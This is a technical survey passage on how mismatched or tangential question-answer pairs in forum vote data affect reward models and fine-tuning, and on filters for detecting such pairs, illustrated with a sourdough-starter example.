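The effects on safety and reasoning reversed between the two experiments, so they probably depend on training details. Chat Hard improved clearly in both. Because that category has polished answers to the wrong prompt, its improvement is the best evidence that random borrowing teaches a model to use the prompt, although part of the gain could come from a weaker bias toward long answers.

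RRM assumes that even the losing answer in a record is acceptable. This suits chatbot data better than forum data, because a language model usually wrote the chatbot answer for that prompt. In the sourdough thread, the rule would mark the joke as better than a good answer about cast iron. Neither reply addresses the question, so the pair should be a tie, and the false label would teach the model that jokes fit. Rosset and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because it ranks any answer posted under a question above the borrowed ones. If 10% of a forum's answers miss their question, roughly 10% of the new pairs will have a mismatched winner, so the data still needs cleaning.

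### Writing wrong answers that look better

Random answers are often obviously off-topic, and forums don't always have a similar question whose answer could be used instead. Park and colleagues had language models write the wrong answers, adapting the method behind LLMBar's GPTInst subset. GPT-4 rewrote each prompt into a similar one that asked for something else, and a separate check confirmed that the two requests differed. GPT-4 then answered the new prompt to produce the wrong answer, while the good answer came from GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset.

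They also asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus for answers with other faults, such as false facts or missing parts. To keep only the difficult pairs, they discarded any that both GPT-3.5 and their own judge model got right. This filter and the earlier checks removed about 60% of the pairs. The final dataset, also called *OffsetBias*, has 8,504 pairs, of which 3,062 have an off-topic bad answer.

Park and colleagues trained one judge on 268,000 ordinary preference pairs and another on the same pairs plus *OffsetBias*. *OffsetBias* made up only about 3% of the combined data, but adding it improved the judge on every LLMBar subset, with large gains on Neighbor and GPTInst. They also trained a reward model partly on *OffsetBias* and merged it with an existing one, which clearly improved performance on Chat Hard. But the *OffsetBias* pairs and LLMBar were built in nearly the same way, so these gains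 overstate how well the models would handle real forum answers.

In *OffsetBias*, the wrong answer is more polished than the right one, so a reward model trained only on such pairs could do well by always choosing the plainer answer, without reading the prompt. Choosing hard negatives by votes avoids this risk because polish then doesn't indicate which answer is right. The 268,000 ordinary pairs presumably keep the model from learning this shortcut, since polished answers often win there, but a developer who raised the share of artificial pairs far above 3% should check for it.

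Changing one property at a time would avoid the problem. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) generate training pairs by altering properties that should affect the score, such as relevance or factual accuracy. If two versions of an answer differ in relevance but match in length and layout, a model can't use length or layout to tell them apart.

### Predicting the question from the answer

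Lu and colleagues leave the preference pairs as they are and change the loss. Their method, CARP, assumes that an answer which addresses a question should contain enough information to reconstruct it. A reader would have a good chance of guessing the question from feeding advice that mentions a harsh smell and says the starter isn't dead, and a much smaller chance from the joke about a date.

They first trained a *decoder*, a simple linear model that takes a numerical description of an answer and predicts the embedding of its prompt. The training set had 20,000 prompts with four answers each. The four answers to a prompt vary in length and tone but share the prompt's subject, so the decoder learns to rely on the subject. A smaller prediction error then indicates a better fit between answer and prompt.

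The researchers include this error in the reward model's training. If *s* is the error for an answer, the loss for a pair is

−ln σ(r(better) − r(worse) + k(s(better) − s(worse)))

where σ is the Bradley-Terry formula and *k* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the labels call for a total of 2 inside the brackets. If the better answer also fits better, the last term might be −1, and the reward model has to learn a gap of 3. If the answer marked as better fits worse, the term might be +1, and the model learns a gap of only 1. The correction therefore weakens what the model learns from an upvoted answer that misses its question.

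To test this, Lu and colleagues had a language model write two longer versions of good answers, one faithful and one that drifted slightly off topic. An ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model preferred the faithful version 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, while the corrected model preferred it 64.2% of the time. The test used at most a few hundred answers. On the full RewardBench, the corrected model raised accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, slightly above the 85.9% from their rerun of RRM. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight chatbot answers, the corrected model raised the length-adjusted win rate only from 48.3% to 49.9%.

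The decoder alone was no better than chance at predicting human preferences, telling preferred answers from rejected ones with 48.7% accuracy. This is reasonable, because both answers in a pair usually address the prompt. The decoder's error also doesn't measure whether an answer is right, so "That smell is mould. Throw it out" would get a good fit score even if it were wrong.

Two features of CARP limit its use on forum data. First, one can often make a good guess at the question from a tangential answer. The recipe's text suggests a question about sourdough starters, so its error may be only slightly larger than that of the feeding advice. Second, Lu and colleagues turn off the correction when the preferred answer fits much worse than the rejected one, which affected about 7% of their pairs. They make this exception because a chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request looks off-topic but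 is the right response. On a forum, an upvoted joke would trigger the same exception, and the model would learn from that pair without correction. A developer using forum votes would have to drop the exception or limit it to dangerous requests.

### Fifteen million vote pairs without borrowed answers

All of these methods add something to ordinary preference data, whereas Wang and colleagues added only more votes. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using the plain Bradley-Terry loss and no answers from other threads. If a model needed answers from other threads to learn to check for fit, more votes shouldn't have helped.

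The researchers measured the loss on three tests whose wrong answers are designed to mislead: LLMBar items from RewardBench, the *OffsetBias* pairs, and answers with inserted factual errors. On all three tests and for every model size, the loss fell as a power law, so each doubling of the training data cut it by about the same proportion. The trained models reached about 90% accuracy on *OffsetBias*.

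A change in how the models treated length offers a partial explanation. Early in training, they agreed with 82% of the votes when the longer answer had won but only 57% when the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second kept rising. A preference for length fits most vote pairs, so learning it initially reduces the loss much more than the exceptions add to it. After that, the exceptions account for most of the remaining loss, and a model can reduce it only by finding something that explains both groups. This may require using the question, since it often determines whether a short answer is enough.

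Enough vote data can therefore teach a model to reject many misleading answers. The evidence about fit in particular is weaker. Only 36% of the bad answers in *OffsetBias* are off-topic, and the researchers don't report the loss on those separately. A model that gives less weight to length will also do better on any test where the wrong answer is more polished. But that alone would raise accuracy only to about 50%, so reaching 90% must take something more.

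These results conflict with Rosset and colleagues' experiment less than they seem to. Choosing between two answers is much easier than finding the top-voted answer among 44 candidates. A model that got 90% of the pairwise comparisons right could still score just 24 on the harder test. The models also range in size from 220 million parameters to 72 billion, and Wang and colleagues started from newer language models trained on far more text. Nobody has reported how Wang and colleagues' largest model performs on Rosset and colleagues' ranking test, or whether hard negatives would still improve it.

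For most developers, hard negatives are cheaper than large-scale vote training. Rosset and colleagues got their improvement with a model that runs on modest hardware, and they took the negatives from data they already had. But developers can also benefit from vote training by starting from a model that someone else has trained. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer2. Its accuracy on *OffsetBias* was 63.8% when they started from an ordinary language model and 82.4% when they started from the one trained on votes. On Chat Hard, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 74.9%. With 800,000 comparisons instead of 7,000, the gains were smaller, at about 7 points on *OffsetBias* and 4 on Chat Hard.

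### Comparing Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora

Before choosing Stack Exchange for the large run, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums.

| Training votes | RewardBench | RMB | RM-Bench | Human preferences in PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4% | 76.7% | 72.5% | 62.8% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 59.5% | 60.7% | 55.1% |
| Quora | 69.0% | 66.1% | 60.9% | 60.2% |

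RMB, RM-Bench and PPE are other benchmarks for reward models. Stack Exchange comes first on all three, as it does on RewardBench. It also has the strictest moderation, but these results don't show that mismatched answers explain the difference, because nobody counted the mismatched pairs in these samples and the forums differ in many other ways, including how long answers are, how visible early votes are and what readers enjoy. The order of Reddit and Quora also depends on the benchmark. Reddit is 8 points ahead on RewardBench, 7 points behind on RMB and about level on RM-Bench. If mismatched answers were the main cause, we would expect the forum with more of them to do worse fairly consistently.

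The subject of the questions seems to matter little. When the researchers trained separate models on Stack Exchange's programming questions, its mathematics questions and everything else, the models' RewardBench accuracy was 83.3%, 83.3% and 85.7%, respectively. The size of the vote gap also made little difference, except that models trained on pairs separated by only one or two votes scored a few points lower on RewardBench than the rest.

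Wang and colleagues scored the pairs with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model and dropped those where the answer with fewer votes scored higher. After this filtering, RewardBench accuracy rose from 69.0% to 85.4% for Quora, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for Stack Exchange. This could mean that the problem is in Quora's labels, and that many of its upvoted answers don't deserve to win.

But the filter would have had much the same effect if Quora's votes had been random. It would have dropped about half of the pairs and kept only those whose labels agreed with the large reward model. The smaller model would then have learned the large model's preferences, which score 91.9% on RewardBench, and nothing from Quora's voters. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern, that filtering makes a model adopt the filter's way of judging. When they trained on only the pairs the filter had rejected,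 the resulting model chose the wrong answer on RewardBench about 80% to 84% of the time, as expected if it had learned the filter's preferences in reverse. They decided against filtering the votes for their main model.

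## What fine-tuning on mismatched pairs teaches a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate every answer in the dataset rather than to prefer some answers over others, so a mismatched pair directly teaches it to answer one question with a reply to another. How often the model repeats the mistake depends on where in the dataset the mismatches fall and on the method used to select its output words.

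### What a model learns from random swaps

Suppose a faulty script gives a share *e* of a dataset's questions a random answer from elsewhere in the dataset. Write p(A | q) for the distribution of answers to question *q* before the fault, and p(A) for its average over all questions, which is the distribution of answers in general. Each question keeps its own answer with probability 1 − *e*, so the answers under *q* now follow the distribution

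d(A | q) = (1 − e) p(A | q) + e p(A)

Fine-tuning minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, *m*, gives to the stored answer. On average over the answers to *q*, this loss is

Σ d ln(1/m) = Σ d ln(1/d) + Σ d ln(d/m)

where each sum runs over all possible answers. The first sum on the right depends only on the data, so training can't change it. The second is zero when *m* equals *d* and positive otherwise. The best fit to the data is therefore the mixture *d*, mismatches included, and more data with the same fault would only bring the model closer to it.

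Suppose *e* = 5%, and a model trained on clean data would respond to the question about saving a sourdough starter with one piece of feeding advice 70% of the time and with other good replies 30% of the time. After the swaps, the best fit gives 66.5% to the feeding advice, 28.5% to the other good replies, and 5% to answers from the whole dataset. If the dataset has a million answers, each gets about 0.000005%. The feeding advice is still more than ten million times as likely as any particular reply about cast iron, so a developer who always takes the most likely answer will see no damage. A developer who samples answers in proportion to their probabilities will get a reply to some other question about once in 20 tries. A user who asks 20 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one such reply.

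Real models choose one word at a time. *Greedy decoding* always takes the likeliest next word, and for the first word, random swaps can change that choice only if the race was close. A lead of more than e / (1 − e), or 5.3 percentage points, always survives. When a model samples, its first few words largely decide which question it will answer, because the weight on answers in general changes from *e* to

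e p(opening) / ((1 − e) p(opening | q) + e p(opening))

Suppose "Your starter is" opens one in ten good replies to the question but only one in 100,000 answers in general. Once the model has written those words, the weight on answers in general drops from 5% to about 0.0005%. Suppose "Season the pan" also opens one in 100,000 answers in general, but only one in a billion good replies to this question. If the model writes that instead, the weight rises from 5% to 99.8%, and it goes on to explain how to care for cast iron. Training on randomly swapped pairs therefore makes the model occasionally give a fluent answer to a different question, and leaves its other answers mostly unchanged.

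### Why tangential answers do more harm per pair

Mismatched answers on a forum correlate with the topic of the question. Recipes for making a starter, for example, tend to appear under questions about starters, so fine-tuning on these pairs concentrates the model's probability on one plausible wrong reply.

Suppose good replies about saving a starter come in 20 equally common wordings, and 5% of such questions are paired with the same recipe instead. A model that learns this distribution gives each good wording a probability of 4.75% and the recipe 5%, so the recipe is the most likely single answer. Greedy decoding might still produce a good reply, because the probabilities of good replies that start with the same words add up. Real recipes also vary in wording, so this example somewhat exaggerates the problem.

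A more serious danger is that mismatches can be far more common for one kind of question than in the dataset as a whole. If 600 of 1,000 questions about saving a sourdough starter are paired with a recipe, the best-fitting model will give a recipe 60% of the time when sampled, and greedy decoding may give one nearly every time. In a dataset of a million pairs, those 600 are only 0.06% of the data. If the same number of answers were swapped at random across the dataset, they would reduce each question's probability of getting a good reply by only 0.06%.

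Two of the experiments below compared forum datasets without counting the mismatched pairs. The others changed something similar, for example by removing the questions or making the answers wrong, so they can test parts of this reasoning. None of the experiments fine-tuned a model on forum data with a known share of mismatched pairs, so they can't measure the harm from a given rate of mismatch on a forum.

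In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how much it matters which questions are paired with "I don't know" answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two sets of trivia questions with equal numbers of these answers. One set used them for questions the model had tended to get wrong before fine-tuning, and the other assigned them at random. The model trained on the first set said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar, while familiarity made no difference to how often the model trained on the random set said it.

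Kang and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions, and made the answer to every unfamiliar training question either B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C. A model seems to answer unfamiliar questions the way its training data answered other unfamiliar questions. If a forum's jokes appeared mainly under obscure questions, a model trained on them might learn to joke when it doesn't know the answer, although Kang and colleagues didn't test this.

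Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, paired harmful requests with good answers to unrelated harmless ones, such as instructions for making coffee, to defend open models against people who fine-tune them for harmful uses. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning was enough to teach the model to give irrelevant replies to harmful requests, and the model kept its general abilities through later fine-tuning on harmless data. So a model can learn to give irrelevant answers to one kind of question while still answering others properly, and a broad benchmark could easily overlook the fault. Forum data is unlikely to be this consistent, since even a badly affected kind of question will have some good answers.

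### Correct pairs can also make a wrong answer likelier

Fine-tuning on a correctly matched question-answer pair can also change how a model answers other questions. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) study how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others, and propose that a model may use phrases or facts from the answer to question B when it answers question A.

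*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on this work, describes the experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from chatbot datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of the right answer and of several other replies. Rewordings of the right answer became more likely early in training and less likely later, as probability shifted toward the exact text of the training answer. Good answers to prompts outside the training set followed the same pattern. But answers to other prompts in the training set became more likely throughout training, although more slowly than the right answer.

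According to the thesis, the difference arises because two effects make these answers more likely. The answers resemble the right answer in being helpful replies, and the model is also learning them under their own prompts. The second effect should be stronger when the two prompts are similar, as with prompts about saving a starter and making one. In one of the thesis's examples, a model asked for a Python function that calculates an F1 score imported a function called "fscore" that doesn't exist in the library, perhaps because informal forum posts about the F1 score use that name.

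This experiment is some of the most relevant evidence on tangential answers, because it concerns good answers to other questions. But the researchers call their account of hallucination hypothetical, and an answer can become more likely without the model ever giving it. A 200-word reply could become a billion times more likely and still be far too improbable to appear. The researchers also didn't use forum data or mismatch any of the training pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much extra damage mismatched pairs do.

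### Training on answers without questions

If fine-tuning taught models which answers belong to which questions, it should fail when the questions are removed. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) by training two 7-billion-parameter models on answers alone, leaving the prompt empty. They used about 1,000 examples from the dataset introduced in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). About 400 of those examples come from Stack Exchange.

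An automated judge compared models trained only on answers with models trained on complete pairs. The answer-only models won about 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality, while untuned models won only 2% to 5% of the time. Fewer than 10% of the training answers revealed the prompt by restating it at the start, and removing most of these restatements made almost no difference.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models learn the connection between questions and answers during their general training. To check, they compared the probability of a prompt's own answer with the probability of an answer taken from a random other prompt. The untuned models gave the prompt's own answer the higher probability in 80% and 75% of cases, and fine-tuning on complete pairs didn't improve this. These figures may understate what the models know, because comparing the probabilities of whole answers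 favors short ones. But random answers are easy to rule out, so the result is weak evidence that models can rule out tangential ones.

Training on answers with an empty prompt teaches a model what answers look like without training it to treat questions differently. When it trains on random pairs, however, it can reduce its loss by ignoring the question. If every pair is a random swap (*e* = 100%), the best fit is p(A), a model whose answers are independent of the question. A developer whose dataset is too scrambled to repair might therefore get better results by deleting the questions than by training on the pairs.

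An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested answer-only training more widely, with four models and three datasets, and examined what it loses compared with training on complete pairs. People judged 84% of answers from a model with 2 billion parameters acceptable, and 90% from one with 9 billion, on average across the datasets. The larger model also won slightly more comparisons against its counterpart trained on complete pairs, at 40% versus 38% for the smaller model.

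Models trained only on answers did worse than those trained on question-answer pairs, mostly in following the details of a prompt. On a benchmark that splits each prompt into separate requirements, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters met 69% of them after answer-only training and 77% after training on pairs. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 74% and 79%. One prompt asked for exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The answer-only model put the keywords first and used commas. Its lists were also sometimes less well organized. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model scored 43.6% after answer-only training and 51.0% after training on pairs, both below the untuned model's 55.7%.

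These losses are a reason to take tangential answers seriously. A model that learned about questions only in general training can tell that a prompt is about thermodynamics or sourdough, but is more likely to miss exactly what the user wants. Correct pairs seem to help the model identify this, and tangential pairs teach it to disregard it. Both groups of researchers also used greedy decoding, which would hide answers to the wrong question if they made up only a small share of the model's outputs.

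In another experiment, An and colleagues added refusals to the training answers, again without the requests that had prompted them. The models then refused unsafe requests nearly as often as those trained on complete pairs. The refusals included explanations of the policy they followed, so the models apparently learned from the text alone when to use them. The purpose of a recipe for making a starter is also fairly clear from its text, which may partly protect a model from learning the wrong use for the recipe, unless the training data repeatedly pairs it with the wrong question.

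Damaging questions without replacing them can do surprisingly little harm. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) shuffled between 25% and 100% of the words in each instruction before fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Performance on normal instructions often stayed about the same and sometimes improved. But a shuffled question still contains words like "starter", "dead" and "save", so the model can often tell what the user wanted. A mismatched question suggests a different answer from the one it is paired with, and does so more clearly when its words are in order.

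Earlier work raised doubts about how much models learn from instructions. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) reports that simplifying the training instructions lowered a LLaMA model's score on classification tasks by only 2.6 points. Guessing at random among the permitted labels got 42.6% of answers right, about the same as an instruction-trained model that had seen fewer than five examples per task. Much of the apparent benefit of training on instructions may therefore have come from learning the permitted format. Learning the format would help less with open questions, which have no short list of permitted answers.

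### Filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers

Zhou and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of fine-tuning on better and worse forum data. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded both models' answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered data scored about 0.5 points higher.

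The filters selected popular questions that made sense from the title alone, then took the top answer if it scored at least 10. They dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. They also removed links and images from the text.

None of these rules checks whether an answer addresses its question, but some would catch mismatches indirectly. Dropping references to other answers removes some replies to fellow users, and using self-contained titles avoids questions like "Is it dead?" The length rule would remove the sourdough joke, but also a correct two-sentence answer. A long enough recipe in an impersonal style could pass if it had the most votes. So the half-point gain shows that selection matters, but part or all of it could come from length and style. ChatGPT may also have favored longer answers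 simply because they were longer.

Zhou and colleagues chose their Reddit examples by hand to avoid popular jokes. The Reddit examples they used for training all came from a creative writing section, where an entertaining reply is usually a good one. They used AskReddit questions, without the answers, only for testing.

### Increasing the share of wrong answers

Some studies raise the share of bad answers step by step. *RobustFT* (2024) reports a model's benchmark scores before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on data with 30%, 50% or 70% noisy answers.

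| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | 30% noise | 50% noise | 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.3 | 63.6 | 52.1 | 40.3 |
| ARC (science questions) | 90.2 | 77.9 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 66.4 | 61.7 | 39.8 | 30.4 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 90.7 | 88.8 | 80.5 | 67.3 |
| FPB (sentiment in financial news) | 83.1 | 88.1 | 60.7 | 35.6 |

The model still improved on FPB at 30% noise, so fine-tuning can teach something useful despite many bad answers. Its other scores fell at every step.

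Accuracy falls more than the mixture formula would predict for evenly spread noise. With MMLU's four options and 70% noise, the right option would keep 30% of the probability and each wrong one would get about 23%, so a perfectly fitted model using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely option, would still be right. Real models are trained on few examples of each kind of question, so they can't average out the noise as well. The wrong answers may also have favored particular options, as tangential answers on a forum would. Either way, greedy decoding protects less against noise in practice than it does in the formula.

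Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10% to 90% of the answers correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply as the correct share went from 10% to 25%, then leveled off. When most of the answers were wrong, obvious errors hurt performance more than subtle ones. The paper calls the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data insignificant in one place and dramatic in another, so it offers little guidance at the error rates a forum dataset might have. For its 100% correct condition, it used the original GPT-4o instead of a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers, so some of the apparent damage from wrong answers could be the effect of fine-tuning itself.

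The bad answers in this study were wrong rather than mismatched. A tangential answer may be true, so a benchmark of factual questions could miss most of what a model learns from it.

The number of passes through the data probably matters too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* also reports that image and text classifiers trained on wrong labels first moved toward the true label, which they could infer from similar examples, and only later memorized the wrong one. If language models behave similarly, a single pass over a large forum dataset is safer than many passes over a small one. Zhou and colleagues made 15 passes over their 1,000 examples, which would give a model many chances to memorize any mismatches. A single pass also protects the model only if similar questions have good answers. If most questions about saving a starter are paired with a recipe, the model will infer from them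 that a recipe is the right answer.

### An analogy from reinforcement learning

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied a different kind of training, in which a model attempts mathematics problems and gets a reward when its final answer matches a reference answer. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean data when 10% of the reference answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were.

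Earlier researchers had found much less harm, but many of their supposedly wrong answers were correct. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of that data, some because a problem had more than one right answer and some because a checker had failed to recognize the right answer in another format. Anyone who deliberately mismatches forum pairs to measure the harm would face a similar problem, since an answer taken from one question sometimes fits another.

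Most of the wrong answers in this experiment were mistakes a model had made. When Zhu and Kang instead used random whole numbers, which they compare to completely mismatched labels, the model ended up 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training. Random answers did more harm than plausible ones, the opposite of what the mixture formula predicts for fine-tuning. This is probably because the model never imitates a reference answer in this experiment. Training on plausible wrong answers mostly rewards mistakes the model already tended to make, while training on random numbers rewards only lucky matches.

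They also tested mistakes that people had made in real data. They took 600 examples from a dataset of questions paired with database queries and corrected the 372 that were wrong. Across five models, training on the uncorrected version gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy. This confirms that natural errors can be harmful, but neither experiment measured their effect in forum data. In reinforcement learning, a reference answer only decides which of the model's own attempts earn a reward, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the model learns to write the wrong answer itself.

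### Training directly on votes

Developers can also train a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes the Bradley-Terry loss and replaces the reward with

r(q, A) = β ln(π(A | q) / π₀(A | q))

where π₀ is the model before this training, π is the model during it, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift. Training raises the probability of the answer marked as better relative to the one marked as worse. Both faults of vote data, the upvoted mismatches and the missing comparisons between threads, therefore affect DPO too.

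*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 preference datasets by training the same 13-billion-parameter chatbot on each. Two of the datasets consisted of forum votes. UltraFeedback, which did best, contains chatbot answers rated separately for qualities such as helpfulness. The table gives results for three of the six categories tested and the average of all six.

| Training data | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Following instructions | Average |
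|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 45.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Stack Exchange | 60,908 | 42.4 | 56.2 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| Stack Exchange, with a reward model | 60,908 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Half a million forum pairs raised the average by only 0.1 or 1.0 points, while about an eighth as many UltraFeedback pairs raised it by 4.2. Coding performance fell, which is especially odd for Stack Exchange because its largest site is for programmers.

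Mismatched answers don't explain the pattern well. The two Stack Exchange samples should have similar shares of mismatched pairs, yet training on the larger one raised truthfulness by 10.8 points, while training on the smaller one slightly lowered it. Coding scores also fell after training on some datasets without forum votes, to as low as 37.7 with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. When Ivison and colleagues used the smaller Stack Exchange sample to train a reward model first, coding rose above its starting level, so the training method explains at least some of the fall. To isolate the effect of mismatches, they would have had to train on the same votes with and without the mismatched pairs.

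Training for too long may add to the problem. Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect" in which running DPO for too long on existing answers makes even the preferred answers less likely. If the votes also mark the correct answer as worse, training makes that answer less likely from the start.

Forum pairs have another weakness even when the votes pick the right answer. Different people wrote the two answers, so they usually differ in tone, length and layout as well as in how well they answer the question. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) tested whether such irrelevant differences interfere with learning. They measured the quality gap between the answers in each pair relative to how much the answers differed overall. Datasets with a higher ratio tended to improve chatbots more (correlation 0.59).

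The lowest ratio came from always marking a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's, without checking the answers. Training on those pairs lowered a small Llama model's win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%, and the chatbots picked up stylistic habits from the stronger model, such as using more emojis. Huang and Goyal didn't test forum data, but the comparison between the sourdough recipe and the correct answer has the same weakness. Even if the correct answer had won the vote, a model could learn only that short answers are better than long ones.

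## Filters that test whether an answer fits its question

Developers can delete mismatched pairs before training if they can find them. Nobody can read millions of pairs, so developers rely on automatic filters. The filters that need the least computation use only vote counts, and those that need the most run a language model on every answer.

The table shows six filters applied to answers paired with the sourdough question. The first three answers come from the original thread. The fourth, with 60 votes, is good advice about cleaning cast iron that a faulty script attached to the wrong question. The numbers are invented to show how each filter tends to behave.

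| Filter | Feeding advice | Joke | Recipe | Cast-iron advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net votes, at least 10 | 4: drop | 90: keep | 30: keep | 60: keep |
| Shared words, at least 8 | 12: keep | 5: drop | 23: keep | 0: drop |
| Embedding similarity, at least 0.5 | 0.70: keep | 0.45: drop | 0.78: keep | 0.15: drop |
| Rank among a million passages, top 2 | 2: keep | 3,000: drop | 1: keep | 400,000: drop |
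| Difficulty score, below 1 | 0.72: keep | 0.93: keep | 0.90: keep | 1.04: drop |
| Judge model's grade, at least 4 out of 5 | 5: keep | 1: drop | 2: drop | 1: drop |

Only the judge model drops the recipe.

### Votes and score gaps

A vote threshold can be applied without the text and removes spam and thank-yous that nobody upvoted, but vote counts don't show why people upvoted an answer. For the sourdough question, a cutoff of 10 drops the only correct answer and keeps the other three, while a cutoff of 2 keeps all four. Rules based on the vote gap between two answers have the same weakness, since the widest gap in the original thread is the joke's lead over the feeding advice. No audit has reported mismatch rates by vote count, so it is unclear whether a higher cutoff generally helps.

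A related filter uses gaps between reward scores instead of votes. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, first train a reward model on all the preference pairs. They then calculate each pair's preference difference,

PD = |r(q, A) − r(q, B)|

and keep the pairs where it is large. Most pairs have only one label, and if 55% of people would prefer A, one label is little better than a coin toss. If 95% would, the label is probably right.

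To test this, they had GPT-4 compare the answers in 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of chatbot comparisons, 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time in the 20% of pairs with the smallest differences, and 83% of the time in the 20% with the largest.

This filter could preserve the worst labels in forum vote data because it uses the absolute value of the score difference and so ignores which answer the label marks as better. A reward model that sensibly scores the feeding advice at 1.2 and the joke at −1.0 gives a difference of 2.2, so the pair stays in the data with a label that favors the joke. The pair also stays if the reward model has learned from votes to prefer jokes, since the difference is again large. *WorldPM* tried a filter that drops pairs where the reward model disagrees with the votes, which would remove the pair in the first case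 but not in the second.

### Shared words

The simplest filters that read the text count the words that a question and answer have in common. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words:

score(q, A) = Σ IDF(w) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL/L̄))

The sum runs over the words *w* in the question. IDF(w) is larger for rarer words, *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the answer, L/L̄ is the answer's length relative to the average, and *k* and *b* are constants. Each occurrence of a word adds less to the sum than the one before.

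This example uses *k* = 1.2 and *b* = 0, so length has no effect, with weights of 6 for "sourdough", 5 for "starter", 4 for "smell" and 3 for "dead". The feeding advice uses the last three words once each and scores 12. The joke uses only "starter" and scores 5. The recipe mentions sourdough three times, the starter ten times and a smell once, and scores about 23. Raising *b* penalizes long answers and could put the feeding advice ahead, but the recipe would still easily pass a cutoff of 8.

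Filtering by word overlap also drops good answers. "It's hungry, so feed it twice a day" shares no informative words with the question, so it would score about 0, the same as the cast-iron advice. Patra calls this the lexical gap and compares how well several methods picked the right answers to questions about computers and the internet on Yahoo Answers. BM25 ranked the right answer first in 35.6% of cases. Another method learns which answer words go with which question words, for example that "century" and "hat-trick" in an answer suggest a question about cricket. It reached 48.5%, and methods based on embeddings reached 66.8% to 70.7%.

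### Embedding similarity

An embedding filter converts the question and the answer into lists of numbers separately, then calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The developer keeps pairs that score above a cutoff. A computer processes each text only once, so this is practical even for very large datasets.

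In the sourdough example, a cutoff of 0.5 drops the joke and the cast-iron advice. No cutoff can drop the recipe and keep the feeding advice, because the recipe has the higher similarity. This problem is realistic because embedding models are usually trained in a way that emphasizes the subject more than what the question asks. The model learns to give each question in a batch a higher similarity to its own answer than to the other answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, used batches of 32,768 pairs to train the E5 model. Few of the other answers in such a batch will be about sourdough, so recognizing the subject is nearly always enough to match a question to its answer. Later training on hard negatives gives the model more practice with close cases.

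Similarity can also mean either that two texts have close meanings or that one answers the other. Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Nomic Embed*, give the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" The closest text in meaning is another version of the question, but the best answer is "Paris is the capital of France." Their model therefore expects a label in front of each text that marks it as a search query or a document. A developer who omits the labels may select answers that resemble the question.

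A fixed cutoff can also remove correct answers to vague questions. *WebFAQ* (2025), a collection of questions and answers from company websites, uses a cutoff of 0.5. This removes a pair in which the question is "Can I test it before purchasing?" and the answer offers 10 free text-message campaigns. The answer was right on the original page, but the stored question doesn't name the product. Some developers may want to drop such pairs anyway, since a model can't learn from the stored text what "it" means.

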